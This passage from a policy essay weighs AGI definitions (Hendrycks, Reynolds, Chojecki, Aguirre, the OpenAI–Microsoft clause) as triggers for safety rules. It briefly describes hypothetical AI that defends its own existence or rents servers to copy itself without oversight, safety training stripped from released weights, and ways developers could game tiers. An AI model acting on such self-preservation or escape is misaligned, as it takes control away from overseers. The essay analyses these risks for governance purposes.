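At *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as *p* falls, low scores count for more. At *p* = 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at *p* = −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5's score drops from 58 percent (one point above the original total) to 24 percent, and GPT-4's drops from 27 to 7. Model A would stay at 90, while Model B would fall to about 38.

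These results are less exact than they look. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 percent. If he had used one thousandth, it would have been about 31 percent. He also points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but percentages on unrelated scales can easily match by chance.

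For safety purposes, the correction also goes in the wrong direction. If a rule required safeguards for models scoring 80 or above, Fourati's measure would exempt Model B, even though it is better than Model A in nine of ten areas. Legg's single-failure test would have the same drawback if used as a safety trigger, since it also exempts jagged systems.

### Dangers outside the score

The scores stop rising at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already has all 10 points for mathematics, so further progress in the subject cannot raise its successors' totals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that model's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, as 98 percent, but the model would still get 10 points for mathematics. Science is worth 2 points, and one sample question is about the shape of a sulphur tetrafluoride molecule. A model that could design a new pathogen would get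 the same 2 points as a good chemistry student.

The weights inside each area were not chosen with danger in mind either. Planning is worth 1 point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly. Keeping a beat and judging which of two notes is higher are together worth more than planning.

The definition almost entirely omits autonomy. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises it for fixing the ten areas in advance, which makes it hard for a company to narrow the test to whatever its model does well. But the paper notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency and does not state whether a system may rely on a person's prompts. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes measuring autonomy separately, on the grounds that CHC scores cover a system's thinking but not what it can reliably do.

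Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a safety threshold. They define several other "strategically relevant" kinds of AI, some of which could arrive before AGI or after it:

- Pandemic AI can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- Cyberwarfare AI can plan and carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Self-Sustaining AI can operate indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its existence.
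- Recursive AI can do all the research needed to create much more advanced AI, without people.

The paper also defines superintelligence and Replacement AI, which does almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Pandemic AI and Cyberwarfare AI are much closer than AGI to what a release rule must detect, because they are defined by the harm they could cause. However, the paper defines each in a single sentence and sets no score at which a model would qualify.

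### Weights and stability

In the same month, the linguist Brett Reynolds proposed an extension of the ten-area test that does have consequences for developers. *From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) argues that intelligence is a "homeostatic property cluster", philosophers' term for a group of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a species, for example, share anatomy and behaviour because reproduction and common ancestry keep those traits together, even though individuals vary. On this view, general intelligence consists of a set of abilities and whatever keeps them working together when conditions change, but a single round of tests can show only the abilities.

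Reynolds first replaces the equal weights. An area's weight is λ*g* + (1 − λ)*s*, where *g* is how closely the ability tracks the general factor in people, *s* is a judgement of how much other abilities depend on this one, and λ is between 0.6 and 0.9. In an illustrative version, reasoning gets 14 percent, knowledge and mathematics 13 each, working memory and reading/writing 12 each, vision and hearing 8 each, long-term storage and retrieval 7 each, and speed 6.

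Under these weights, a system with no lasting memory can still get a high score, which is the problem Reynolds starts from. Storage now counts for 7 percent instead of 10, so Model B rises from 90 to 93 and GPT-5 from 57 to about 64.

It is also doubtful that weights from human data suit machines. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes a study of 591 models on 12 tests that found a strong general factor but no interpretable set of broad abilities beneath it. A preliminary analysis of four benchmarks found that one factor explained 92 percent of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64 percent once reasoning models had appeared. Four benchmarks are too few to establish a new structure, but the change is a reason not to fix the weights in law.

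Reynolds's main remedy for the memory problem is a set of three stability indices, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Profile stability.** Testers run the ten-area test, then repeat it after delays, with tools removed or with the questions reworded. They calculate the average correlation *r* between the original profile and the new ones, and the index is (1 + *r*)/2.
- **Durable learning.** Testers teach the system new facts and procedures, then test it in fresh sessions after one, three and seven days, without tools or earlier text. The index is the average share that it retains.
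- **Error decay.** The system gets five attempts at tasks it initially does badly, with minimal feedback. The index is the proportional fall in its error rate, reduced if some attempts make matters worse.

The combined index is the geometric mean of profile stability, error decay and durable learning. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 on these gets about 0.54, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67. Reynolds points out that if every area score halves, the profile keeps its shape and profile stability stays at 1. Reynolds therefore wants testers to report the drop as well, but leaves it out of both the combined index and the tiers.

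### Three tiers of duties

The tiers are the part of the proposal most like a deployment category. A system has to meet every condition in a tier's row to enter that tier.

| Tier | Weighted score | Combined stability | Further condition | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Enhanced monitoring | Above 60% | Above 0.75 | None | Quarterly capability assessments, reports on training data and design |
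| B: Safety review | Above 75% | Above 0.85 | Durable learning above 0.7 after three days | Independent safety audits, outside attempts to make the system misbehave, publication of results |
| C: General-purpose designation | Above 90% | Above 0.9 | All three indices above levels calibrated on people | Restrictions on deployment, alignment tests, assessment of effects on society |

Reynolds defends the structure of the proposal but calls its cut-offs templates, and wants regulators to set real ones after seeing scores from many different models.

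One of Reynolds's examples is a system with a weighted score of 55 percent and a stability of 0.91. It is stable enough for Tier A or B, and even passes Tier C's cut-off for combined stability, but its score is too low for any tier, so it triggers no duties. This is the intended result, since the system lacks breadth, but it is less reassuring for some other systems with the same score. A model with full marks for reasoning, general knowledge, reading and writing, and both kinds of long-term memory, plus GPT-5's marks for speed, would also score about 55 on the illustrative weights. It could work as a text-based research assistant, and it would fall outside every tier even if its developer had trained it to be an expert in virology.

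Systems with high scores can also fall outside every tier. Because no index can exceed 1, combined stability can be above 0.75 only if each of the three indices is above 0.42. A model that retains less than 42% of what testers teach it therefore cannot enter any tier, however capable it is. GPT-5's score of 64 is high enough for Tier A, but a model with no long-term storage would have a durable learning index close to zero. Model B, which scores 93, would be excluded for the same reason.

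Developers could exploit this by submitting a model without persistent memory, which would keep it out of every tier, and selling the memory as a separate product. Reynolds tries to prevent inflated scores, for instance by choosing the test conditions at random and publishing the random seeds only afterwards. But once a high score brings audits and restrictions, developers have more reason to want a low one.

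Reynolds's treatment of tools has a similar drawback for safety testing. If a system scores 90 percent with its tools and 45 percent without them, Reynolds would credit it with 45, because the rest depends on tools that may fail. This makes sense for judging how intelligent the model is, but a safety test should use the higher score, since an attacker would keep the tools switched on.

### How much breadth and memory matter for safety

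Measuring both is still reasonable on safety grounds. An elaborate fraud or attack usually takes several skills, and when a system has only some of them, people have to supply the rest. Those people may make mistakes, refuse or get caught, and a broader system needs fewer people. Breadth also makes it harder to list every dangerous use in advance, so a developer that tests only for known dangers is more likely to miss others.

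Durable learning adds the risk that a model will change after its developer has tested it, and it may also let the model manage longer projects. Reynolds predicts that raising the durable learning index by 0.2 would improve planning and sustained tool use more than it would improve answers to single questions. This is plausible but still to be tested. None of the paper's four predictions is about harm.

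Stability can make a system more or less dangerous. In a later paper, Reynolds imagines a system whose results on a 100-item test stay exactly the same when the conditions change, but ten of the items carry a high expected loss both times. The system is stable because it repeats the same serious errors. A model that reliably gave correct instructions for making a nerve agent would also be stable, and most people would consider it more dangerous than an unreliable one.

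The same paper explains what evidence a regulator would need before relying on a score. A score can describe a system's performance on a set of tests, measure an underlying ability, predict what will happen elsewhere, or guide a decision, and each use needs its own evidence. Before a score could serve as a safety trigger, someone would have to show, across models from several developers, that higher-scoring models can cause more severe harm. Nobody can show this yet because scores have been published for only two models, both from OpenAI.

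There is good reason to doubt that a system's total score is closely linked to how dangerous it is. A model with full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, and none for anything else, would have a total of 40. It could not see, hear or remember the previous day, but with specialised training it might give expert help with a biological weapon. A program that only designed proteins would score close to zero but might be dangerous in the hands of a skilled biologist. Tests for particular dangerous abilities can identify both systems, while a cut-off on the total score would miss them unless it were low enough to include nearly every chatbot.

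The separate area scores are more useful than the total, and the score for long-term storage may be the most useful. Much safety testing assumes that the model people use next month will be the one the developer tested before release. If a new model scored well above zero for storage, that assumption would fail. Its developer would need to repeat the safety tests while the model was in use, even if the model's total score was far below 100.

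## Two proposals that attach safety conditions to early AGI

Two proposals from 2025 focus on what an AI system does on its own, which counts for little in tests of human cognition. Przemyslaw Chojecki's *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* includes a level named "Baby AGI", with a numerical test that depends heavily on whether a system can improve itself. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence, and wants the strictest rules for systems that are strong in all three. Only Aguirre explains in detail what should happen to a system that qualifies.

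### The test for "Baby AGI"

Chojecki's levels of autonomous AI (AAI) run from AAI-0, software that follows a fixed script, to AAI-5, superintelligence. Testers score a system from 0 to 1 on ten axes: autonomy, generality, planning, memory, use of tools, self-revision, coordination, physical action, accuracy of its beliefs, and output per dollar. The physical action axis is optional for software. A weighted geometric mean combines the scores into an overall index, *C*.

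"Baby AGI" is AAI-3. Its most unusual condition concerns κ (kappa), the rate at which an agent improves itself for each unit of resources it spends:

κ = (increase in *C*) / (resources spent)

The resources include computing time, paid services and human operators' time, all converted into a common unit. The agent's κ must reach a minimum value, κ*, in more than one domain.

The planning score is the average length of the chains of dependent steps that the agent can complete, divided by a target length, and must be at least 0.7. For coordination, testers compare one agent with a team of copies or specialised agents that has the same total budget. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the team achieves, reduced if the team gets stuck or communicates too much, and must be at least 0.5.

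The agent must also sustain a project for at least 30 days. In one of Chojecki's planned tests, it would build and maintain a small software product for a month while bugs appeared and the libraries it relied on changed. Finally, it must find and adopt at least one new family of tools without help. Its results on tasks that need the tools must improve significantly, and the improvement must disappear when testers disable the tools. Disabling them is a good check because it shows whether they caused the improvement.

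The level below, AAI-2, requires an agent to improve itself in one domain for seven days in a row. The agent must also keep at least 80 percent of its original index for a week, without human repairs, while the software around it changes. AAI-4, "Full AGI", requires an agent to match human professionals in every family of tasks, at a cost competitive with expert teams. "Baby AGI" requires a generality score of only 0.5, so an agent could qualify while falling short in many kinds of work.

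### A hypothetical agent

Suppose an agent develops billing software for small businesses. An auditor sets κ* at 0.010 for every $1,000 the agent spends, requires it in two domains, and sets the target plan length at 20 steps.

| Condition | Agent's result | Score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | After it spends $10,000 on improving itself in each domain, programming rises from 0.50 to 0.62 and data analysis from 0.48 to 0.59 | κ = 0.012 and 0.011 | 0.010 in both |
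| Planning | Completes chains of 15 dependent steps on average | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Coordination | One agent scores 0.60 and a team scores 0.84, but 10 percent of team runs get stuck | (0.24/0.40) × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Memory over a 30-day project | Scores 0.78 for retaining information and 0.80 for retrieving it | 0.79 | 0.7 |
| New tools | Adopts a payments service, which raises related tasks from 0.30 to 0.65; they return to 0.30 without it | Passes | One new family |

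If the agent also meets the default minimums on the other axes, such as 0.75 for autonomy and 0.4 for self-revision, it is a "Baby AGI".

The result depends on choices that Chojecki leaves to the auditor. If the auditor also counts staff time and this doubles the agent's costs, both values of κ halve and the agent fails. The auditor must also choose two reference points for each axis, a baseline that counts as 0 and a target that counts as 1. The table uses the raw scores, but if the coordination baseline were a raw score of 0.1, the agent's 0.54 would become 0.49, and it would fail on that axis too.

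Chojecki wants auditors to publish κ*, the reference points and the accounting rules before an audit and keep them fixed while they compare systems. This would stop an auditor from adjusting the rules to suit a result. But two honest auditors could still disagree about whether the same agent is a "Baby AGI", so a regulator would have to set the constants itself.

The paper offers no evidence that the thresholds are in the right places. It describes a benchmark but leaves the tasks to future work, and its only results are invented numbers that show how a report might look. Chojecki describes one imaginary system, the "Orchestrator", as approaching AAI-3, though it meets only one of the nine default minimums that apply to software. Another imaginary system scores zero for self-revision but has an index of 0.40, although the paper's formula gives an index of zero to any system that scores zero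 on a weighted axis.

### Self-improvement as a trigger

A system that can improve itself may become more dangerous after testing ends, so κ measures something a safety rule should consider. Chojecki also offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, an AAI-3 agent will reach superintelligence with finite resources. One assumption, that every axis rises by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources until the agent reaches the next level, comes close to assuming the conclusion.

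The theorem also assumes that the agent's rate of improvement never falls, which cannot be true indefinitely because the index cannot exceed 1. An agent that started at 0.60 and gained 0.01 for every $1,000 spent would reach the maximum after spending $40,000, and its rate would then have to fall to zero. The theorem therefore gives a regulator no reason to think that a real "Baby AGI" will become superintelligent.

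The same ceiling makes κ awkward as a safety trigger. A system with an index of 0.95 has little room to improve, so it could fail the condition on κ that the tests for "Baby AGI" and full AGI share. Chojecki suggests an alternative measure of improvement that gives more weight to gains near the ceiling, but keeps the original test. Neither measure would cover a very capable system that had stopped improving.

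κ also measures how efficiently an agent improves, whereas a safety agency would care about how fast it improves. An agent with half the required κ but ten times the budget would improve five times as fast as one that only just passed. Chojecki recommends reporting the rate of spending where speed matters, but it is not part of the test.

A high level is meant to give a software agent more freedom to work unsupervised, whereas a safety rule would place more restrictions on it. The paper sets no conditions on the agent's release, and its only numerical safety requirements are for robots. A "Baby AGI" robot, for example, must average at least 50 hours between safety incidents, including near misses. This is a sensible condition for trusting a robot, but a law that imposed precautions on "Baby AGI" robots would not cover a robot that had an accident every hour, because that robot would not meet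 the safety requirement for the label.

Sixteen days later, *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) redefined AAI-3 as agents that can plan, learn and adapt across many kinds of task, and no longer called it "Baby AGI". Sustained self-improvement now appeared in the description of AAI-4. The paper also suggests that safety protocols for autonomous agents could monitor κ. This is probably a better use for κ, because a developer could repeat its safety tests whenever an agent had improved by a certain amount, without having to decide whether the agent was a "Baby AGI".

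### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) warns of other dangers besides self-improvement. He expands AGI as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the most acute risks come from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence. When a system lacks autonomy, people decide whether to act on its output. A narrow system is more predictable because it keeps to the work it was designed for, so a self-driving car will not commit fraud. A less intelligent system, such as a personal assistant with limited abilities, can do less damage and is easier to manage. A system that is strong in all three can pursue goals across many fields in ways that people may be unable to predict or follow.

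AI Frontiers' *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (2025) describes how an AGI could open cryptocurrency wallets, make payments and rent servers to run copies of itself, all without human oversight. A chatbot that only explained how to do these things would still need a person to do them.

Aguirre's "full" AGI is very demanding. It performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at the level of top experts or better, which no single person can do. His nearest equivalent to early AGI is "expert-competitive" AI, which does most tasks at expert level but has limited autonomy. The rules do not wait for full AGI, because they depend on whether a system is "strong" in each property:

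- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or "can easily be made to" do so.
- Generality is strong if it has a wide range of uses, performs tasks it was not specifically trained for and has a significant ability to learn new ones.
- Intelligence is strong if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do this across a broad range of tasks.

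The number of strong properties determines a system's risk tier. In tiers RT-2 and RT-3, the developer must present a safety case, an argument supported by evidence that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | "AI weak in autonomy, generality, and intelligence" | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | "AI strong in one of autonomy, generality, and intelligence" | No requirement | Possibly a safety case approved by national authorities, depending on risk and use |
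| RT-2 | "AI strong in two of autonomy, generality, and intelligence" | Registration with the developer's national authority | A safety case "bounding risk of major harm below authorized levels", and independent audits; national authorities must approve them wherever people can use the model |
| RT-3 | "AGI strong in autonomy, generality, and intelligence" | National authority approves a safety and security plan | A safety case "guaranteeing bounded risk of major harm below authorized levels", plus requirements for cybersecurity, controllability, a permanent kill switch, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use |
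| RT-4 | A model that also exceeds either compute cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited until an international agreement lifts the cap |

This is a full deployment category, and it takes effect earlier than most release rules. The developer of an RT-3 system needs approval before training, and so before anyone in the company can use it. But nobody can measure the autonomy of a model that does not exist yet. Aguirre emphasises that training can produce unexpected abilities, so the authority would have to rely on forecasts and then check the finished model.

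Until such regulation is in place, Aguirre would make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems strictly liable, which means they would have to pay for any harm even if they had not been careless. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, that it used little computation, or that it was reliably safe and controllable. Aguirre hopes this will lead companies to build AI tools instead of AGI.

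### How strong is "strong"?

All three properties are matters of degree, so the tiers depend on judgement. Suppose an agent runs a marketing campaign for a month and asks an employee to approve its plans once a day. If that counts as significant oversight, the agent may be in RT-2. If the employee approves everything after a quick glance, it should be in RT-3. Companies would have a strong incentive to add approval steps that change nothing. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre warns that people may end up merely clicking "yes, go ahead".

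His examples show that the definitions are hard to apply consistently. He lists GPT-4 as strong only in generality, which puts it in RT-1. He lists MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that learns to play games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT-2. It is hard to see why a game-playing program should need stricter safeguards than a chatbot that can discuss chemistry and write code.

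Aguirre acknowledges that his categories are points on a continuum. He would reserve precise limits for what governments should prohibit and let institutions manage the many unclear cases below those limits. Industry groups, working with governments and non-profit organisations, would develop more detailed standards. The developer would have to make the case for lighter treatment, so an unclear case would not automatically benefit it. This is reasonable, and regulators in other industries make similar judgements, but the standards would have to exist before anyone could say which tier a system was in.

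Counting strong properties can also miss a danger that comes from just one. A narrow model that has expert knowledge of virology and only answers questions would be in RT-1, alongside self-driving cars, and might not need a safety case. Aguirre says in a footnote that such a model should probably be in a higher tier. The exception is sensible, but it means the tiers need separate tests for dangerous abilities.

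### Autonomy that someone adds later

A passive model could pass the approval process in RT-2 and then become an RT-3 system when a customer connected it to a harness such as BabyAGI.

Aguirre partly anticipates this by counting a system as autonomous if someone can easily make it autonomous. A developer that wants to avoid strict liability by calling its model passive would have to show that the model would remain passive "even under modest modification". Authorities should therefore classify a model based on how it behaves with the best harness that outsiders could readily build. That would make the test more useful, but authorities would have to decide how much work counts as "easy" and repeat the test as harnesses improved.

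A developer might instead train the model to refuse to act on its own, but this offers little protection if outsiders obtain the model's weights. Users removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for about $200 in server fees, according to AI Frontiers. Aguirre agrees that risk assessments should assume people will remove any removable safeguards from widely available models. He thinks it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that nobody can easily turn into an agent. He suggests deliberately limiting a model's ability to plan, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what actions to take. Either approach would make the model less useful, so companies would probably adopt one only under the threat of liability.

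### The compute caps

Aguirre believes that nobody could control superintelligence and wants a limit on AI development that is hard to dispute. He proposes limiting computation because authorities can measure it and only a few companies make the necessary chips. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication.

The training cap is 10^27 FLOP, more than any AI system had used when Aguirre published the essay in March 2025. The total includes the computation that went into preparing data and into other models that supplied training material, so a developer could not avoid the cap by training a huge model and then using its answers to teach a smaller one. Developers would also have to register training runs above 10^25 FLOP.

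The cap on running a model is 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to process text at human speed, so a system with the same needs could run about 30,000 times faster than a person under the cap. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at much greater length, needed roughly 10^20 FLOP per second to match human speed on a set of abstract puzzles, so the cap would limit such a system to about human speed on those puzzles. The cap is stricter in practice for systems that need more computation for each answer.

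Aguirre proposes to enforce the caps partly through security features in the chips. Large clusters would need regular permission from a remote authority to keep running, and the chips would report how much computation they had done. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually supervise the system. Building this system would be a major undertaking, but it would give regulators information they could not get by testing a finished model.

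The caps would become weaker as developers learned to do more with the same computation. Aguirre cites a study that found the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at the same rate, then after three years a developer could use 10^27 FLOP to match a model that originally needed about 1.6 × 10^28. To keep the same limit on ability, the agency would have to lower the cap to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Models that were legal when trained could then exceed the cap, and the agreement would need a rule on whether people could keep using them.

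Aguirre concedes that a fixed cap would not stay useful for long if progress were this fast. The agency could lower the cap to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could guarantee safety. He regards the caps as a backstop that would allow time for other regulation, and expects that computation may eventually become largely irrelevant as a measure of risk. That is a fair defence of a temporary cap, but it also means the caps cannot make up for weaknesses in the lower tiers, since a model could be dangerous long before it reached either limit.

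### A capable model that acts only when asked

A new model could match human experts in most fields, including virology, but only answer questions, without using tools or changing itself. Under Chojecki's test it would not be a "Baby AGI", because its rate of self-improvement would be zero. It would not even reach AAI-1, which requires an agent that can use at least three tools. That rating would be correct as a measure of autonomy, but it would not show that the model might help someone develop a biological weapon.

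Aguirre would put the model in RT-2 if it were difficult to turn into an agent, though its knowledge of virology might move it up a tier. In RT-2, the developer would have to register the model before training and get approval for a safety case and audits before release. The developer could avoid strict liability on the grounds that the model was passive, so someone harmed by it would usually have to prove that the developer was at fault. If a simple harness could make the model an effective agent, it would be in RT-3 and the developer would lose that protection. Aguirre expects it to be hard to keep models this capable passive, so this one would probably be in RT-3.

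The proposals also disagree about a model that starts work only on request but can then continue for weeks without supervision. Aguirre would call it strongly autonomous because he judges autonomy by how much people oversee the work, regardless of who started it. Chojecki would give it a high score for autonomy but would not call it a "Baby AGI" unless it also improved itself. If a customer later added software that let it revise its own methods, it might qualify, and someone would have to audit it again to find out.

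## AGI as a trigger in OpenAI's Microsoft contract and charter

Chojecki and Aguirre wrote proposals, but OpenAI and Microsoft made AGI a condition in a contract. For almost seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so the label had financial consequences. OpenAI also promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI first.

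### The 2019 licence

In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed money for computing power. OpenAI said that selling a product would have changed its focus, so it would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

The licence excluded AGI. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, the purpose was to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of new AI abilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and now its president, told Fortune (2019) that the company also had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would hold back pre-AGI technology if licensing it was contrary to the mission. OpenAI could therefore refuse to license a dangerous system without first deciding whether it was AGI.

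Microsoft stood to lose its claim on the most valuable system OpenAI might ever build, but it still expected to profit from Azure, its cloud service. In an email that GeekWire found in court filings, Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make most of its money through Azure.

The only public definition was in OpenAI's April 2018 charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The 2019 announcement suggested a more ambitious standard, an AGI that could see connections across disciplines that no human could. A system might do most paid work better than people without being able to do this.

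The charter's definition is hard to apply before release. As The Daily Star's *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out, it may be impossible to measure a system's performance at paid work without deploying it in the real world, and the economic value of many jobs is hard to define. The system itself can also change that value. If a system outperforms people at work that earns 55 percent of all wages, and competition from it halves the pay for that work, the work's share of wages falls to about 38 percent. The system then no longer qualifies as AGI, although it is as capable as before.

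OpenAI later stated on its website that its nonprofit board would decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover such a system. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat in November 2023 that it was unusual to give a board this decision, though he saw no legal obstacle. He also warned that Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission.

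Later that month, the board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who returned within days under a new board. Microsoft had no seat on either board. In text messages included in the court filings, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer told Altman which candidates for the new board they opposed. Microsoft's advice therefore partly shaped the board that could deny it access to AGI, although the messages GeekWire quotes do not mention AGI.

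### A test of $100 billion in profit

In December 2024, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement contained a more specific test for AGI. According to the report, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion.

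This protected Microsoft, which would lose its rights only once OpenAI had the means to pay its early investors in full. OpenAI, which had accepted $10 billion from Microsoft in January 2023, would have to wait longer to be free of the licence. The companies had not published the agreement, so it is unclear how the test fitted with the board's power to decide. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft was reportedly worried it would declare AGI prematurely. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* gives a stricter version of the test, in which a system must outperform people at most economically valuable tasks and actually generate the $100 billion.

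Profit is a poor measure of generality. A narrow system that could only design drugs might earn $100 billion, like the trading algorithm in Legg's objection to money tests. A general system might make no profit at all. Suppose one brings in $60 billion a year and costs $50 billion to run. It would take ten years to make $100 billion in profit. If a competitor forced OpenAI to cut its prices by a sixth and sales volume stayed the same, revenue would fall to $50 billion and the profit would disappear, even though the system's abilities had not changed.

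The profit target came from the amount OpenAI had promised its early investors. If OpenAI had promised twice as much, a system would have had to make twice the profit to count as AGI.

Profit is an even worse guide to danger. It mostly comes after release, so a system would usually pass a test of actual profits long after it needed safeguards. A model that OpenAI withheld because it could help someone design a pathogen would earn nothing from customers and might never pass. Strict safeguards can also reduce sales, so a tightly restricted system might take longer to pass.

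The phrase "ability to generate" avoids some of these problems, because OpenAI could assess a system before selling it. But someone would have to forecast the system's price, costs and competition, and nobody could tell from those forecasts whether the system could help build a weapon. The test was a reasonable way to protect investors' returns, but that is a different purpose from deciding when a system needs safeguards.

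### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Its new agreement with Microsoft also reduced the consequences of such a declaration, and in April 2026 OpenAI announced an amendment that reduced them further.

| Right or payment | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
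| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Until AGI | Licence no longer exclusive; OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

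Under the previous terms, a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's pre-release research, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The new terms gave Microsoft access to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", a phrase OpenAI did not explain. By October 2025, little therefore remained of the original aim of keeping AGI out of a commercial licence. The terms that still depended on the AGI label mostly concerned money, exclusivity and trade secrets.

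OpenAI still had good reason to declare AGI. Transformer reports that Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was roughly 20 percent, so a verified declaration would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue. Microsoft would have lost those payments, its exclusive rights and its access to research, including models that OpenAI intended only for internal deployment. Earlier in 2025, Nadella had dismissed self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", which may be fair, though his company stood to lose from such a declaration.

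Given the stakes, it made sense to involve outsiders, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* reported that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how it would define AGI. The panel also had no announced role until OpenAI declared AGI. That suited the contract because OpenAI would gain from a declaration. A safety rule has to work even when the developer would rather not declare AGI, so its panel would need the power to examine a model on its own initiative.

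Under the agreement, Microsoft could now pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI gave no figures but said the thresholds were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. Computing power is only a rough proxy for ability, but the companies could measure it during training, before any panel could assess the finished system.

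In February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it had not changed. They still did not publish the definition. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of revenue, so each company stood to gain or lose the same things from a declaration of AGI as in October.

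That arrangement lasted two more months. OpenAI wanted to offer products on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft feared that this would violate their Azure contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The April amendment let OpenAI sell through any cloud provider and capped its payments to Microsoft. OpenAI gave up the chance to end those payments early by reaching AGI, as well as the 20 percent that Microsoft had been paying it from Azure sales of its models. Microsoft lost its exclusivity, but a declaration of AGI could no longer cut short its licence or the payments it received.

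OpenAI described its payments to Microsoft as "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", from which Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The announcement does not mention AGI, so this is an inference, though a strong one. As of November 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* page no longer names anyone to decide whether the company has attained AGI. When Brockman commented in September 2026 on the arrival of AGI, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft did not depend on whether he was right.

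### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's charter addressed the worry that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Brockman explaining that OpenAI's mission was to make sure AGI went well for the world, not necessarily to be the one to build it.

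OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This would take effect before anyone had built AGI, while there was still time to slow down. But it depends on a forecast, and nobody can forecast AGI precisely enough to distinguish a rival with a 30 percent chance of succeeding in any given year from one with a 25 percent chance. Over two years, the first has a 1 − 0.7² = 51 percent chance, so OpenAI should help it, while the second has a 44 percent chance, so OpenAI can keep competing.

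The charter does not specify who should make the forecast or judge whether a rival is safety-conscious. Assistance could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computing power, and it is unclear what OpenAI should do if two rivals qualify or if one refuses its help. In practice OpenAI would judge its own obligation, and it could lose much of its business by deciding that a rival qualified. The promise also applies only when someone else is ahead, so OpenAI would not have to slow down if it were the closest to AGI.

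OpenAI still cited this promise in a 2023 post about its plans for AGI. On April 26, 2026, the day before the companies announced their amended deal, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* and left the promise out. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did write that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This prediction doesn't commit OpenAI to cooperating, but it could at least apply when OpenAI is in the lead.

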